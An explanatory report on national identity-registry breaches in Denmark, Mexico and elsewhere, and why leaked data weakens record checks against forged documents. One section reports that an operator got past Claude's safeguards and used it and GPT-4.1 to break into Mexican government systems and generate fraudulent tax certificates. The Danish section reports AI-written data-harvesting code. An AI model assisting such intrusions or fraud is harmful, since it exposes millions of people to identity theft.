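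CPR-administrationen closed the company's access, and Egelund ordered a broad security review of the system. The government kept its digital security hotline open from 8 a.m. to midnight for the following days. At the briefing on 6 October, police said they had not identified or charged anyone and were contacting police forces in other countries.

### Did AI write the program?

After the announcement, an anonymous person told the Danish newspaper Politiken that they were behind the attack. Politiken's *Angrebet på 8,7 millioner cpr-numre var skabt af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that this presumed hacker had "vibe-coded" the program that collected the numbers, meaning they told an AI system what they wanted and let it write the code. The newspaper asked two experts to review the program, which is more than 40,000 characters long, and they judged that AI had written it, according to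 B.T.'s *Medie* (2026).

The person also told Politiken that any AI model released in the past year or so could have done the same. They denied having strong technical skills and cited a mistake in the code as evidence. The program searched for people born in 1877 instead of 1977, so people born in 1977 are missing from the material the person shared with the newspaper.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. The person showed Politiken a large set of data, and their count of 8,749,975 numbers is close to the official figure of about 8.8 million, although that figure was already public by then. The experts' opinion on the code is independent evidence that AI wrote it. The claim that any recent model could have done it is only the person's opinion, and people who claim responsibility for an attack have reasons to make it sound easy.

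If AI did write the program, it is unclear how much difference this made. Programmers were writing software for repeated lookups long before AI could, and a skilled one would not have needed help. AI may have mattered because this person was not skilled. By their own account, they could not have written the 40,000 characters of working code and did not notice an error of a century in it, yet they collected the details of most people on a national register.

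The person told Politiken that they had no plans to sell or leak the data. Even if they meant it, this offers limited reassurance, because they have already given material to a newspaper and nobody can confirm how many other copies exist. People born in 1977 may not be safe either, because the only evidence that their numbers were not taken is their absence from the set Politiken received.

### Why the register is hard to close

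Dray Agha, a manager at the security company Huntress, told Martin that the incident showed the risk of a highly centralised national database that private companies can access directly. One obvious response would be to remove that access.

Each of the 1,039 companies with access has a fairly ordinary reason for it, such as finding a customer who has moved. Without the register, they would have to ask customers directly or rely on old lists, and more letters about debts and insurance would go to the wrong address. The register's roughly 30,000 direct users also include hospitals and municipalities, which could not work without it.

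The register's budget also depends on this use. CPR-administrationen earned 72.7 million kroner from sales in 2025, including 37.8 million from customers outside the state, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*. Those outside customers provided about 40 per cent of its total ordinary income of 94.2 million kroner. The office can refuse customers who break the rules, but it is unlikely to propose ending sales altogether.

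CPR-administrationen employed the equivalent of 14.3 full-time staff in 2025, although a contractor runs the computer systems. So few people probably could not look closely at what a thousand companies do with their access. The annual report, signed in March 2026, announced a spot check that year on whether ten public authorities monitored their own staff's lookups, as their terms required. It also promised a new product that would let customers load records of their own lookups into their security software. Both measures were sensible but relied on customers to monitor themselves. In 2025 the office made stronger logins compulsory for people using its website, but it added automatic monitoring of lookups only after the September breach.

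With so many customers, even a small risk at each one becomes a large risk for the register. If each of the 1,039 companies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of having its access misused in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misuse that year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰³⁹, or about 65 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and an optimistic one for the many firms too small to employ a security specialist.

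B.T. reports that on 9 October the ministry sent all 1,039 companies a letter reminding them of the rules. The rules require each company to have a person responsible for security and to check regularly which employees can access the data. In a firm with two employees, the person responsible for security probably has other duties too.

Shutting out private companies would not have prevented Denmark's earlier leaks. In 2014 an error at the economy and interior ministry put the CPR numbers of more than 900,000 people online for nearly an hour, according to The Local's *900,000 social security numbers leaked*. They were on the "Robinson list" of people who had asked not to receive advertising by post. A year later, two unencrypted CDs with CPR information on more than five million people went by mistake to the Chinese visa centre in Copenhagen. The authorities said at the time that there was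 no evidence anyone had copied them. Both leaks came from mistakes in handling large files rather than from an intruder, and the register still sends out about 120,000 data files a year.

### The November breach

On 23 November 2026, the Danish authorities discovered that someone had again gained unauthorised access to the register, this time to the CPR numbers of 11,000 people. The ministry said its new technical monitoring of lookups had stopped the misuse (B.T., *Hjemmeboende 18-årig sigtes for ulovligt at hente 11.000 CPR-numre*, 2026). People with name and address protection were again not affected.

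The police were also much faster. On Tuesday, East Jutland police charged an 18-year-old man with unauthorised access to another's data system and seized computers and a phone at the house south of Aarhus where he lives with his parents. B.T. reports that they arrested him and released him shortly afterwards, while Euronews' *Denmark arrests teenager over data breach affecting 11,000 people* (2026) describes him as detained. The police have not said how he responds to the charge. Euronews treats the September breach as a separate attack.

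The two breaches give a rough test of the monitoring. In September, an invoice revealed the misuse after ten days, when the intruder already had 8.8 million records. The November intruder got 11,000, which would have taken about 18 minutes at the average pace of the September lookups. Monitoring may not explain the whole difference, because the November intruder may have worked more slowly or not wanted more records. The comparison is still good evidence that the register could have had a much better alarm before October.

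The monitoring did not prevent the November breach, which came less than two months after the ministry sent every company a stern letter. The monitoring also did little to help the 11,000 people whose numbers were obtained, though most of them had probably lost the same data in September.

### Claimed and confirmed losses elsewhere

Martin lists Argentina, Turkey, India and Israel as other countries with reported population-scale breaches of national registries. The intruders gained different things in each case, and the size of the loss is still disputed in some.

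In October 2021 a Twitter account published the identity card photographs and personal details of 44 well-known Argentines, including the president and Lionel Messi. The data came from RENAPER, the national registry that issues Argentina's identity cards. Around the same time, a hacking forum user offered to look up any Argentine for a fee and claimed to have data on the entire population of about 45 million. The interior ministry denied that anyone had broken into the database and said that an authorised health ministry account had looked up 19 photographs at the moment they appeared on Twitter.

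A reporter for the news site The Record then tested the seller by asking for the details of an Argentine of the reporter's choosing, and the seller supplied them. This proved that the seller could query the registry or had much of its data, but not that the seller had a complete copy, since anyone with working access could have looked up one name. The test is consistent with both the small confirmed loss and the claimed loss of everyone's data. The difference matters to Argentines because the state could end access by closing an account, but a copy would still be in circulation today.

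India's 2018 case also involved queries. The Tribune, a newspaper, reported that one of its journalists paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees and ten minutes later received a login to a service that returned the name, address, photograph and phone number behind any Aadhaar number. UIDAI replied that its biometric data were safe and that nobody could misuse the other details without a fingerprint or iris scan. But the details could be misused where staff accepted a printed Aadhaar letter instead of scanning a fingerprint. UIDAI also filed a police complaint that named the reporter.

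In 2021 an intruder downloaded the document photos of about 286,000 people from an Estonian state database, and police soon arrested a man in Tallinn. The authorities told those affected that they did not need new identity cards, because a photograph, a name and an identity number are not enough to log in to the country's public services. They could give this advice because the cards hold private keys. In a country where banks accept customers on the basis of a face image and an identity number, the authorities would have had to give different advice.

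Senegal's identity card agency suspended its services in early 2026 after a cyberattack. A criminal group claimed to have taken citizens' records and biometric data, while the agency assured people that the integrity of their data was intact. In computer security, "integrity" means that nobody has altered the data. Copying a database does not alter it, so the assurance did not contradict the group's claim.

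France's ANTS, the agency through which people apply for identity cards, passports and driving licences, confirmed in the spring that account holders' details had leaked. The interior ministry said 11.7 million accounts were affected, fewer than someone selling the data had advertised. The data was mostly names, email addresses and dates of birth. It is less useful than the Danish data for passing a record check, but it would help someone write a convincing message impersonating the agency.

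Compromises in 2026 also affected Lithuania's Centre of Registers, which keeps property and company records, and Latvia's road traffic agency, which registers vehicles and drivers. These records can help an impostor because a relying party may well treat a correct vehicle registration or property address as a sign that it has the right person.

Official figures are not always more reliable than sellers' figures. Sellers benefit from claiming a large number because they want buyers or a ransom. Agencies want to avoid alarm, and they make their first statements before anyone has finished counting. The Danish figures are more reliable than most because the register charges for each lookup, which gave its operator a reason to count them exactly. Where an operator has no log of lookups, its statement that nothing was taken may only mean that it found no trace.

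### Old data that are still true

Sellers also exaggerate how new their data are. A file that circulated in 2026 as that year's Israeli population registry held data from 2005. It may come from a copy of the registry that a contractor for the welfare ministry stole in 2006. That copy contained details of about nine million people, living and dead, and had been circulating on the internet for years when Israeli authorities announced six arrests over it in 2011.

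In 2016, a website published a database of nearly 50 million Turkish citizens, including their names, national identity numbers, addresses, dates of birth and parents' names. The Associated Press checked ten non-public identity numbers against the names in the file, and eight matched. Turkish ministers called the leak an old story and pointed out that the total resembled the number of voters on an electoral roll from about 2009. The data were genuine but several years old.

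A buyer who paid for a current Israeli registry got an old copy instead, and a journalist who reported a new breach would have been wrong. A government that believed such a claim would look for an intruder in its present systems, even though the data was taken two decades earlier. Checking a sample for recent births and marriages is a quick way to date a file. It is more informative than checking whether the entries are real, because in an old copy they usually are.

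The file's age protects the people in it much less. Someone who was 30 in 2005 has the same date of birth, the same parents and almost certainly the same identity number in 2026. In Denmark, identity numbers rarely change. In 2023 its register listed about 107,000 numbers that the office had replaced since 1968 because of a corrected birth date or a change of legal sex, equal to about 1 per cent of the 11 million people ever registered. Addresses and surnames change far more often, and children born after the file was copied are missing from it.

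Records from an old copy of a registry will pass some checks and fail others, depending on what the relying party compares. A check of name, date of birth and number will accept most records in a twenty-year-old file. Adding the current address would reject outdated records of people who have moved, but people who have stayed put tend to be older, and fraudsters often prefer to target older people.

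### Copies held by private checkers

Shops, landlords, employers and websites also lose identity data. When they have to check someone's age or identity, they often photograph the document and keep the picture, partly to prove later that they did the check. Over a few years they build up archives that would interest a fraudster more than the Danish list, because the pictures include faces.

Cannabis dispensaries must by law check every customer's age, and many copy the customer's identity document to do so. Images of customers' passports have leaked from such shops. In 2020, security researchers at vpnMentor reported that a company supplying software to American dispensaries had left the records of more than 30,000 people exposed online, including scans of identity documents. A leak of driving licence scans has reportedly reached 153 million images, which would make it larger than most national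 registries.

In October 2025 the chat service Discord said an attack on one of its suppliers might have exposed the identity document photographs of about 70,000 users. The supplier handled appeals from people Discord had judged too young. The attackers claimed to have more than two million photographs, and Discord called the figure false and part of an attempt to extort money. As in Argentina, the attackers claimed a loss many times larger than the one the organisation acknowledged, and outsiders had no good way to check either figure.

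People can find out which population registry holds their records, and Danes can also look up which organisations receive updates about them. Nobody keeps a similar list of the shops and websites that hold an image of a person's passport. If one of these images leaks, the person may never find out, and the supplier that lost it may be a company they have never dealt with, so they may not know to replace the document.

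A bank or other relying party that receives a clear photograph of a genuine licence can't tell whether the licence holder took it that morning or a shop took it three years ago. As more businesses keep such photographs to show that they checked customers' identities, the photographs become somewhat weaker evidence for other businesses that ask for them.

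## False documents that contain true data

A forger can use a leaked registry to put a real person's details on a document that the state never issued. The details match the registry because they came from it. The document photographs that leak from shops and websites, by contrast, mostly show licences and passports that the state did issue.

### What makes such a document false

Suppose someone makes a tax certificate for Ana, the invented bank customer, with her correct name, address and taxpayer number. Ana might mistake it for her own copy. The certificate is false only because the tax authority did not issue it.

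In this kind of forgery, everything written about the person is correct, but the stated issuer did not make the document. Many documents also carry details about themselves, such as a serial number and a date of issue. The issuer assigns these, and a forger who has only a list of residents does not know them. The Danish list from September 2026, for example, contains names, addresses and CPR numbers but no passport numbers. An office that asks the issuer whether it issued a passport with a particular number, and to whom, is checking the document, although this resembles looking up the person. Leaked images of genuine documents weaken this check because they show the serial numbers too.

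A false photo card that carries a real person's data usually shows the impostor's face, because the impostor has to match the picture. A record check seldom reveals this, because many registries send banks only text. India's e-KYC is an exception because UIDAI also sends a photograph, and a bank that looks at it would notice a different face.

### Other frauds that look similar

A false document that contains true data easily passes a check against official records, because all the details belong to a real person. The same check works well against invented people, provided that the registry is complete and the bank compares all the details together. In the United States, a common way to invent a person is to combine a real Social Security number, often a child's, with a made-up name and date of birth. Lenders call the result a synthetic identity. Largely because of this fraud, Congress ordered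 the Social Security Administration in 2018 to answer lenders' queries electronically.

An altered genuine document is one that the issuer produced and somebody later changed. A teenager might change the year of birth on a driving licence to buy alcohol. If the shop could compare the licence with the registry, it would find the wrong year, but it would detect a substituted photograph only if the registry returned a photograph. An altered document is harder to detect by examination than an outright forgery, because the card, the printing and most of the security features are real.

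An impostor may use a genuine document that they have stolen, bought or borrowed from a sister who looks similar. The document passes the record check, and it also passes the document check unless the owner has reported the loss and the issuer has revoked it. To detect the impostor, the relying party has to notice that the face does not match or ask for a PIN that the impostor does not have.

| Fraud | Record check | Document check | Holder check |
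|---|---|---|---|
| False document with true data | Passes | Fails | Passes if the photograph is the impostor's; impossible if there is no photograph |
| Invented identity | Fails | Fails, unless the state has issued the document | Passes if the photograph is the impostor's |
| Altered genuine document | Fails if the registry holds the detail that somebody changed | Fails if the examiner finds the change | Passes if the new photograph is the impostor's |
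| Genuine document in the wrong hands | Passes | Passes until the issuer revokes it | Fails |

"Fails" in the table means that a competent check ought to expose the fraud. Real clerks miss things, and some checks never take place.

One of these frauds can also lead to another. An official who accepts a false birth certificate containing true data may issue a genuine identity card based on it, and a bank that sees the card years later has no practical way to discover that the certificate was false. Offices that issue documents therefore have more reason than anyone else to check that the papers they receive are authentic.

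### Why a match seems to prove the document

A clerk who compares a certificate with the registry and then accepts it is relying on an argument, though few clerks would spell it out:

1. The details on this document match the registry.
2. Either the issuer made the document or somebody else did.
3. Somebody else would be very unlikely to get all the details right.
4. So the issuer very probably made the document.

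The clerk has just observed the first premise, and the second is true of any document, so the argument depends on the third, which concerns how hard the data are to obtain, not the paper, ink or signatures. When the third premise holds, the argument is good. Someone who makes up a ten-digit number for a named stranger will almost certainly get it wrong, so a clerk who finds the right number on a certificate can fairly conclude that its maker had access to official records.

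A leak makes only the third premise false, because strangers now know the person's details. The clerk still types in the same details and sees the same confirmation on the screen, which probably explains why organisations are slow to change their procedures afterwards.

The third premise was never quite true, since employers, accountants, landlords and former spouses could fill in a certificate correctly even before any leak. The old argument held up because such people are few and usually have something to lose. A leak gives the same information to strangers.

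Asking for more details helps only if the leaked data do not include them. Civil registries hold several of the details traditionally used for such checks, including parents' names and place of birth, so a thief with data from both a tax registry and a civil registry could answer many of the extra questions. Similarly, comparing the document with a second registry adds evidence only if the forger could have obtained one set of data without the other.

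The record check still works against invented identities and those of dead people, so a bank should keep it. But the bank can no longer treat a match as evidence that the document is genuine.

### 100,000 applications

A hypothetical bank illustrates the loss. It receives 100,000 applications a year, 1,000 from forgers and 99,000 from honest people. It compares each application with the registry, and 98 per cent of the honest applicants pass. The other 1,980 have moved house, changed their surname or mistyped a digit, and the bank turns them away or asks them to try again.

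Before any leak, forgers have to work from guesses and partial data, and only 2 per cent of them pass the bank's check. Out of 100,000 applications, 1,000 of them false, the bank accepts 97,020 honest ones and 20 false ones, so about one accepted application in 4,852 is false. Without the check, it would be one in 100. The bank also rejects 1,980 honest applications and 980 false ones, so an investigator who picks up a rejected file has about a one-in-three chance of finding a fraud.

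Suppose a bank checks 100,000 applications against a civil registry. One per cent of them are false, and the bank accepts only 20 of those. If the registry then leaks and forgers pass the check as often as honest people do, the bank accepts 980 false applications. These are 1 per cent of the 98,000 it accepts, the same share as before the check. Forgers are also 1 per cent of the 2,000 applicants it rejects, so the check no longer helps the bank identify them, and it still turns away 1,980 honest applicants.

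By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted application is false equal the odds before the check, multiplied by the forgers' pass rate and divided by the honest applicants' pass rate. Before the leak, the ratio of the pass rates is 2/98, or 1/49, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 4,851. After the leak, the pass rates are equal, so the odds do not change. This remains true if the bank tightens the comparison so that only 90 per cent of honest applicants and 90 per cent of forgers pass, which would only inconvenience more customers.

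The invented pass rate of 2 per cent for forgers before the leak is probably too low, at least in a country where gyms and telephone companies hold everyone's identity number. If 40 per cent of forgers could already pass, the leak would do less additional damage.

| Share of forgers who pass | False applications accepted | False share of accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 20 | 1 in 4,852 |
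| 40 per cent | 400 | 1 in 244 |
| 98 per cent | 980 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 per cent | 1,000 | 1 in 98 |

Honest applicants sometimes fail record checks because they make careless mistakes or because the registry is out of date. A forger who copies from the registry reproduces its details exactly, including its errors. Forgers with a recent copy of the registry could therefore pass slightly more often than honest applicants, in which case a perfect match would be very weak evidence of fraud.

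A leak may also attract more forgers. If false applications rose from 1,000 to 5,000 in every 100,000, and 98 per cent of them passed, the bank would accept 4,900, or 245 times as many as before the leak. False applications would make up 5 per cent of those accepted, again the same as their share of all applications.

Now suppose the bank adds a real document check, which 98 per cent of honest applicants and 2 per cent of forgers pass, and which does not depend on knowing the person's details. Of the 980 false applications that passed the record check, about 20 also pass this one, which is roughly the number that got through before the leak. The bank also turns away about 1,940 more honest people. A second record check would stop as many forgers only if they lacked the data needed to pass it.

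### The Mexican breaches of 2025–26

In February 2026, the Israeli cybersecurity start-up Gambit Security announced that someone had used commercial AI tools to break into Mexican government systems, according to *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by ThePrint. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026) reports that Gambit published a full technical report on 10 April, after delaying it to give the affected bodies more time to respond.

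According to Gambit, the campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and reached nine public bodies. Most accounts attribute it to one person, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group. Either would be a very small operation for the amount of data involved. Gambit attributes about three quarters of the remote activity to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

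*Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the security company SOCRadar's summary of Gambit's report, lists the losses for each affected body.

| Public body | Records that the operator took, in Gambit's account |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory records |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
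| State of Mexico government | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records and millions of population registry entries |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records |
| National electoral institute (INE) | About 13,800 voter card records |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims |
| Monterrey water utility | A few thousand procurement and bid records |

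For the other two, the Tamaulipas state government and Mexico City's health department, SOCRadar mentions compromised systems but gives no count of records.

If these figures are right, the operator obtained most of what an impostor would need to pass a Mexican record check. The tax registry supplies the RFC, and the civil and population registries supply births, parents and the CURP. The voter card is the photo ID that Mexicans show most often, but only a small part of the claim about voter records is confirmed. SOCRadar distinguishes the roughly 13,800 voter records the operator took from the "tens of millions estimated accessible". Headlines often merge such figures, as happened with Argentina's registry in 2021.

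### How far to trust the totals

Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so 195 million taxpayer records cannot mean 195 million living taxpayers. Companies also have tax numbers, and a registry keeps records of people who have died or stopped working, as the Danish one does. Some people may also appear more than once. Gambit's report, as quoted by Live Science, uses the phrase "195 million identities", but "records" would probably be more accurate.

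The civil registry figure of 220 million records is stranger, since it amounts to about 24 for each of Mexico City's roughly nine million residents. The registry goes back generations and records marriages and deaths as well as births, and the city's systems may also hold entries from elsewhere in the country or several copies of the same entry. The sources also disagree on the number. Live Science quotes Gambit's report as listing "295 civil records", in a sentence where every other figure is in the millions. The word "million" may have been dropped, but 295 million would still conflict with the 220 million figure. It seems safest to say that Gambit claims a very large loss from the civil registry and that its size is uncertain.

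Gambit's February announcement put the theft at 150 gigabytes. The larger tax, civil, vehicle and property totals add up to about 488 million records, which leaves around 300 bytes for each. That is enough plain text for a name, two identity numbers and an address, but far too little for a photograph or a scanned certificate. Compressed text would take up less room. By this rough test, the totals are possible, but the operator can have taken only text for the great majority of people.

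The figures, including the 195 million, also come from a single source, Gambit's report. SOCRadar and Live Science both work from that report, and SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* relays another news site's account of Gambit's findings, so the same number appearing on several websites is not independent confirmation.

Gambit had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. It released the research together with the news that it had raised $61 million and was coming out of "stealth", the period in which a start-up operates without publicity. SOCRadar ends its summary by recommending its own products. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, but dismissing everyone with something to sell would leave very little evidence, because security companies discover a large share of the breaches that become public.

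### Tax certificates with live data

Miranda (2026), in *USMCA in the age of AI*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, reports that the operator who extracted the taxpayer data also generated fraudulent tax status certificates and filled them with real data from the tax authority's systems.

The tax status certificate, or *constancia de situación fiscal*, lists the details a taxpayer has registered with SAT, including name, RFC, address and tax regime. It has no photograph. Mexican companies have asked for it so freely that SAT had to clarify that nobody may demand one as a condition for issuing an invoice or paying wages, according to Garrigues' *Mexico*, which adds that those who do may face penalties. Companies wanted the certificate because the details on their invoices must match the tax registry, and any sheet with correct data meets that need, whoever printed it. The problem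 arises when these companies get used to treating the sheet as proof that they are dealing with the taxpayer.

A false certificate of this sort is a pure example of a false document that contains true data. An employer in Guadalajara who receives one by email and compares the name and RFC with SAT's records will find that they match. The employer cannot use it to check the holder's identity because there is no face to compare. The data were also recent, so even an employer who checked the current address would find it correct. This makes these certificates harder to catch than any made from a twenty-year-old copy of a registry.

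The remaining check is the document check, which the operator failed. Miranda writes that the operator could not forge the certificate's digital seal, which SAT makes with a private key, so anyone who verified the seal could tell that the certificate was false. Without that verification, she writes, the false certificates were nearly indistinguishable from real ones. A digital seal is a long string of characters, and people can't tell a valid one from nonsense by looking at it.

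This is reassuring only to the extent that Mexican banks, employers and landlords verify seals, and none of the accounts of the case gives a figure for how many do. A company that asks for the certificate only to copy the RFC into its accounts has little reason to verify anything. Miranda's description of the certificates as "dangerously effective" is therefore a judgement about how recipients behave. It is plausible, but she does not cite a case of anyone accepting one.

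SAT already lets anyone check another kind of document, the electronic invoice, on its website by entering the invoice's identifier and both parties' tax numbers, as Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) describes. This is a document check because the user asks the issuer about one particular invoice. A forged invoice with both companies' real tax numbers but an invented identifier would return no match.

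Passing the check on the same website shows that an invoice is genuine, but not how someone obtained it. In December 2025 a group calling itself ByteToBreach claimed to have data from SAT, and somebody offered 120,000 electronic invoices for sale. The evidence for the claim included stolen invoices that passed SAT's public check. SAT replied that the check is open to everybody by design and denied that anyone had hacked its invoice app. The invoices could have come from elsewhere, since each has at least two parties and any of them could have lost it.

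### The e.firma keys

Stolen private keys would be a greater worry than the certificates, because a document with a valid signature passes checks that a false certificate fails. El Cronista explains that an e.firma, the key Mexican taxpayers use to sign returns, expires after a set period unless the owner renews it. Miranda writes that the operator went after e.firma private keys along with tax numbers, biometrics and contact details. She does not say that the operator obtained any of the keys, and SOCRadar's list of losses does not include them.

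SAT seals tax certificates with its own key, which is separate from the keys taxpayers use to sign. Someone with a stolen e.firma may be able to sign as that taxpayer, but someone with SAT's key could seal certificates for every taxpayer. No source on the case claims that anyone has taken SAT's key.

### Denials

The tax authority (SAT) and the electoral institute both denied Gambit's account. SAT had not commented when Claims Journal published the first version of Bloomberg's story on 25 February, but in the updated version, carried by ThePrint, it said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months and had strengthened its cybersecurity.

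SAT's denial came before Gambit published its detailed report in April, though Gambit may have shown the authority some of the evidence privately. Finding no evidence of a breach in the access logs doesn't establish that nobody got in, particularly if an intruder had enough control over the systems to tamper with the logs. SAT's separate denial about its invoice app, from the end of December, responds to ByteToBreach's claim, not Gambit's.

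Jalisco's government said that nobody had breached its systems and that the incident affected only federal networks. SAT and the electoral institute are federal bodies, so if Jalisco is right, at least one of their replies is probably wrong. The Monterrey water utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, a period that ended only days after the campaign began. SOCRadar describes the utility as the one place where good maintenance largely held the operator off, so the utility's denial is fairly close to Gambit's account. Mexico's national digital agency did not comment on the breaches. The governments of the State of Mexico, Michoacán and Tamaulipas did not answer Bloomberg, and neither did Mexico City's civil registry, which would know most about the disputed 220 million records.

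The AI companies had less reason to embellish, since the story embarrassed them. Anthropic told Bloomberg it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts involved. Its representative acknowledged that the user eventually got past Claude's safeguards, but said Claude still refused some later requests. The company said it trains Claude on examples of such misuse and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included "probes", built-in detectors that can disrupt misuse.

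OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. This seems to conflict with Gambit's finding that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on 305 of the tax authority's servers. Both could be true if the model refused some requests and answered others. OpenAI made its statement before the April report gave those numbers.

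Anthropic's answer is the best outside support for Gambit's claims, because the company could examine its own records of the accounts. It supports the claim that somebody used Claude in a real campaign against Mexican government systems. There is good evidence that the attack happened but much weaker evidence for its size, because Anthropic's comments to Bloomberg did not address how many records left those systems. The evidence for the false certificates is limited to whatever material Gambit recovered, since neither SAT nor the AI companies mentioned them in their published replies.

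### What remains unknown

No published account identifies the operator. Gambit has not attributed the campaign to any known group and does not believe a foreign government was behind it.

It is also unclear what the operator did with the identities. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the attackers "were trying to compromise every government identity they possibly could", and Gambit said they particularly wanted a large number of government employees' identities. Simpson suggested, in comments quoted by Live Science, that they may have been aiming to create fraudulent identities. None of the accounts describes anyone who suffered a loss because of a false certificate or stolen record from this campaign. Nor does any account give the number of certificates the operator made or report that anybody presented one to a bank, an employer or an office.

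Even if people did use these false certificates, evidence of it might be slow to appear. The victim is the taxpayer whose details are on the certificate, who may hear nothing until a debt or a tax demand arrives in their name. Whoever accepted the certificate has correct data on file and no reason to look at it again.

Tracing a fraud back to this theft would also be difficult, because Mexican data were leaking from several places at once and the contents of a false certificate would not reveal which leak had supplied them. On 30 December 2025, while the operator Gambit describes was supposedly at work, a hacker group called Chronus released data from at least 20 Mexican public institutions, including SAT, according to Riviera Maya News' *Massive 2026 Hack in Mexico* (2026). The data included names, addresses, RFCs and CURPs. Mexican officials said that month that they were investigating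 breaches at various public institutions, but Bloomberg could not establish whether these were related to the campaign in Gambit's account.

The seal is more useful here because a relying party can verify it long after accepting the document. A Mexican company that filed a new supplier's tax certificate in January 2026 after checking only that the name and RFC were correct can still verify the seal in the original file. The result would not identify the thief, but it would show whether SAT issued the certificate, which comparing the data could not do.

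## Fraud with stolen taxpayer identities

Tax authorities pay money out as well as collecting it, which makes them an obvious target for people using stolen identities. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, repays about £159 billion a year, almost three quarters of it VAT, according to its annual report (HMRC, 2026). In the same volume, the state auditor treats these repayments as a particular risk because the rules let some taxpayers claim money back without having overpaid. HMRC therefore can't check every claim against what the person paid in.

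Tax records are also useful outside the tax office because mortgage lenders trust them as evidence of income, and banks and suppliers accept a tax registration as a sign that a business exists. That trust made the false Mexican certificates worth producing.

### Refunds, accounts and papers

In the simplest version of the fraud, a thief files a tax return in someone else's name, claims a refund and asks for payment into a bank account that isn't the victim's. The name, taxpayer number and date of birth are all correct, so the return passes a record check. The victim may learn about the fraud only when they file their own return and the tax authority replies that it already has one.

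A thief may also use online services to get into Ana's tax account, or to open one in her name if she has never had one. The account may show her income and employer, and it may let the thief change the bank details for a refund that the authority actually owes her.

Other frauds rely on false documents. A fraudster can use a false tax certificate to convince a bank that it is dealing with a registered trader, or a false invoice to claim VAT that nobody paid.

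Some taxpayers hand over their details willingly. In June 2026 HMRC arrested two men over a suspected £153 million scam on TikTok. *Two arrested over suspected £153m TikTok tax scam* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that they are accused of promising people financial rewards for personal information. Someone who gave away their details for a reward is probably less likely to report the fraud than someone whose details were leaked.

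### Get Transcript

In January 2014 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched Get Transcript, a web service that let taxpayers view and download their tax records. A transcript could include the income that employers had reported and the line-by-line details of a return. Some also contained the Social Security numbers of children, a former spouse or a childminder.

The main account of what went wrong is *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. Users entered a code that the IRS sent to an e-mail address of their choice, which showed only that they could read that mailbox. They then supplied five personal details and answered "out of wallet" questions, whose answers a thief would not find in a stolen wallet. The IRS ran the questions using a credit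 bureau's data.

On 14 May 2015, IRS security staff noticed that many confirmation e-mails had bounced. They traced the e-mails to suspicious internet domains, and the IRS took the service offline a week later. When the IRS (2015) announced the breach on 26 May, it explained that the thieves had obtained Social Security data, dates of birth and addresses from sources outside the agency before visiting its website.

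TIGTA's figures for the first group of attempts that the IRS identified show how little the questions added.

| Step | Attempts | Passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five personal details | 224,688 | 151,943 | 68 per cent |
| Out-of-wallet questions | 151,943 | 124,870 | 82 per cent |

The questions were meant to be the harder step, but more than four in five impostors who reached them passed. Anyone who had collected the first five details had usually collected the rest too. Some of the failures were due to system errors. Overall, 56 per cent of attempts succeeded, and impostors obtained a transcript in 113,383 cases.

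The official count of victims then grew for nine months. The IRS first reported that thieves had opened about 114,000 accounts, then added 220,000 in August 2015 and another 390,000 in February 2016 (IRS, 2016). TIGTA used the combined total of 724,000 in *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen IRS's Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016). Thieves had also tried and failed to open about 576,000 more.

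The later additions are less certain than the first group. TIGTA found most of them by looking for e-mail addresses used on ten or more taxpayers' accounts, and the IRS pointed out that a tax preparer or a relative might innocently do that. TIGTA's audit counted 355,262 successful accesses among the accounts the IRS had missed, fewer than the 390,000 the IRS announced. But 28 per cent of the taxpayers the IRS had missed had an identity theft marker on their tax accounts by January 2016, so many of them were certainly victims of some form of identity theft.

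By the end of November 2015, the IRS had received 59,970 returns under Social Security numbers from the first group of 113,383 that arrived after the breach and looked worth reviewing. It treated 34,201 of these returns as likely identity theft and stopped about $119 million in refunds. It paid about $62 million on another 22,318 that it did not treat as identity theft. Real taxpayers must have filed some of those, so $62 million is closer to an upper limit on the loss from these returns than to an estimate of it. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer data at risk, TIGTA says* reports an earlier figure of about $39 million from the IRS commissioner, which came from an unfinished review.

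Before the breach, the IRS had rated the risk of impostors using Get Transcript as low, both for itself and for taxpayers. It later concluded that the risk had been high. Until July 2015, the system did not limit how many accounts one e-mail address could open. Eleven years later, Denmark's population register lacked a similar alarm.

### What replaced the questions

When the online service returned in June 2016, users also needed a code that the IRS sent to a mobile phone registered in their name. The agency has since handed many of its online identity checks to ID.me, a private company that compares applicants' photo ID with their faces, either by software or in a video call. NIST now forbids using the old questions to verify identity.

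Better checks on one way of getting taxpayer records did not improve the others. A later TIGTA report found that the controls on the Transcript Delivery System, which tax professionals use to order their clients' records, still fell short of federal standards, according to Accounting Today's *IRS transcript system still vulnerable to cybercriminals*.

### The 100,000 British accounts

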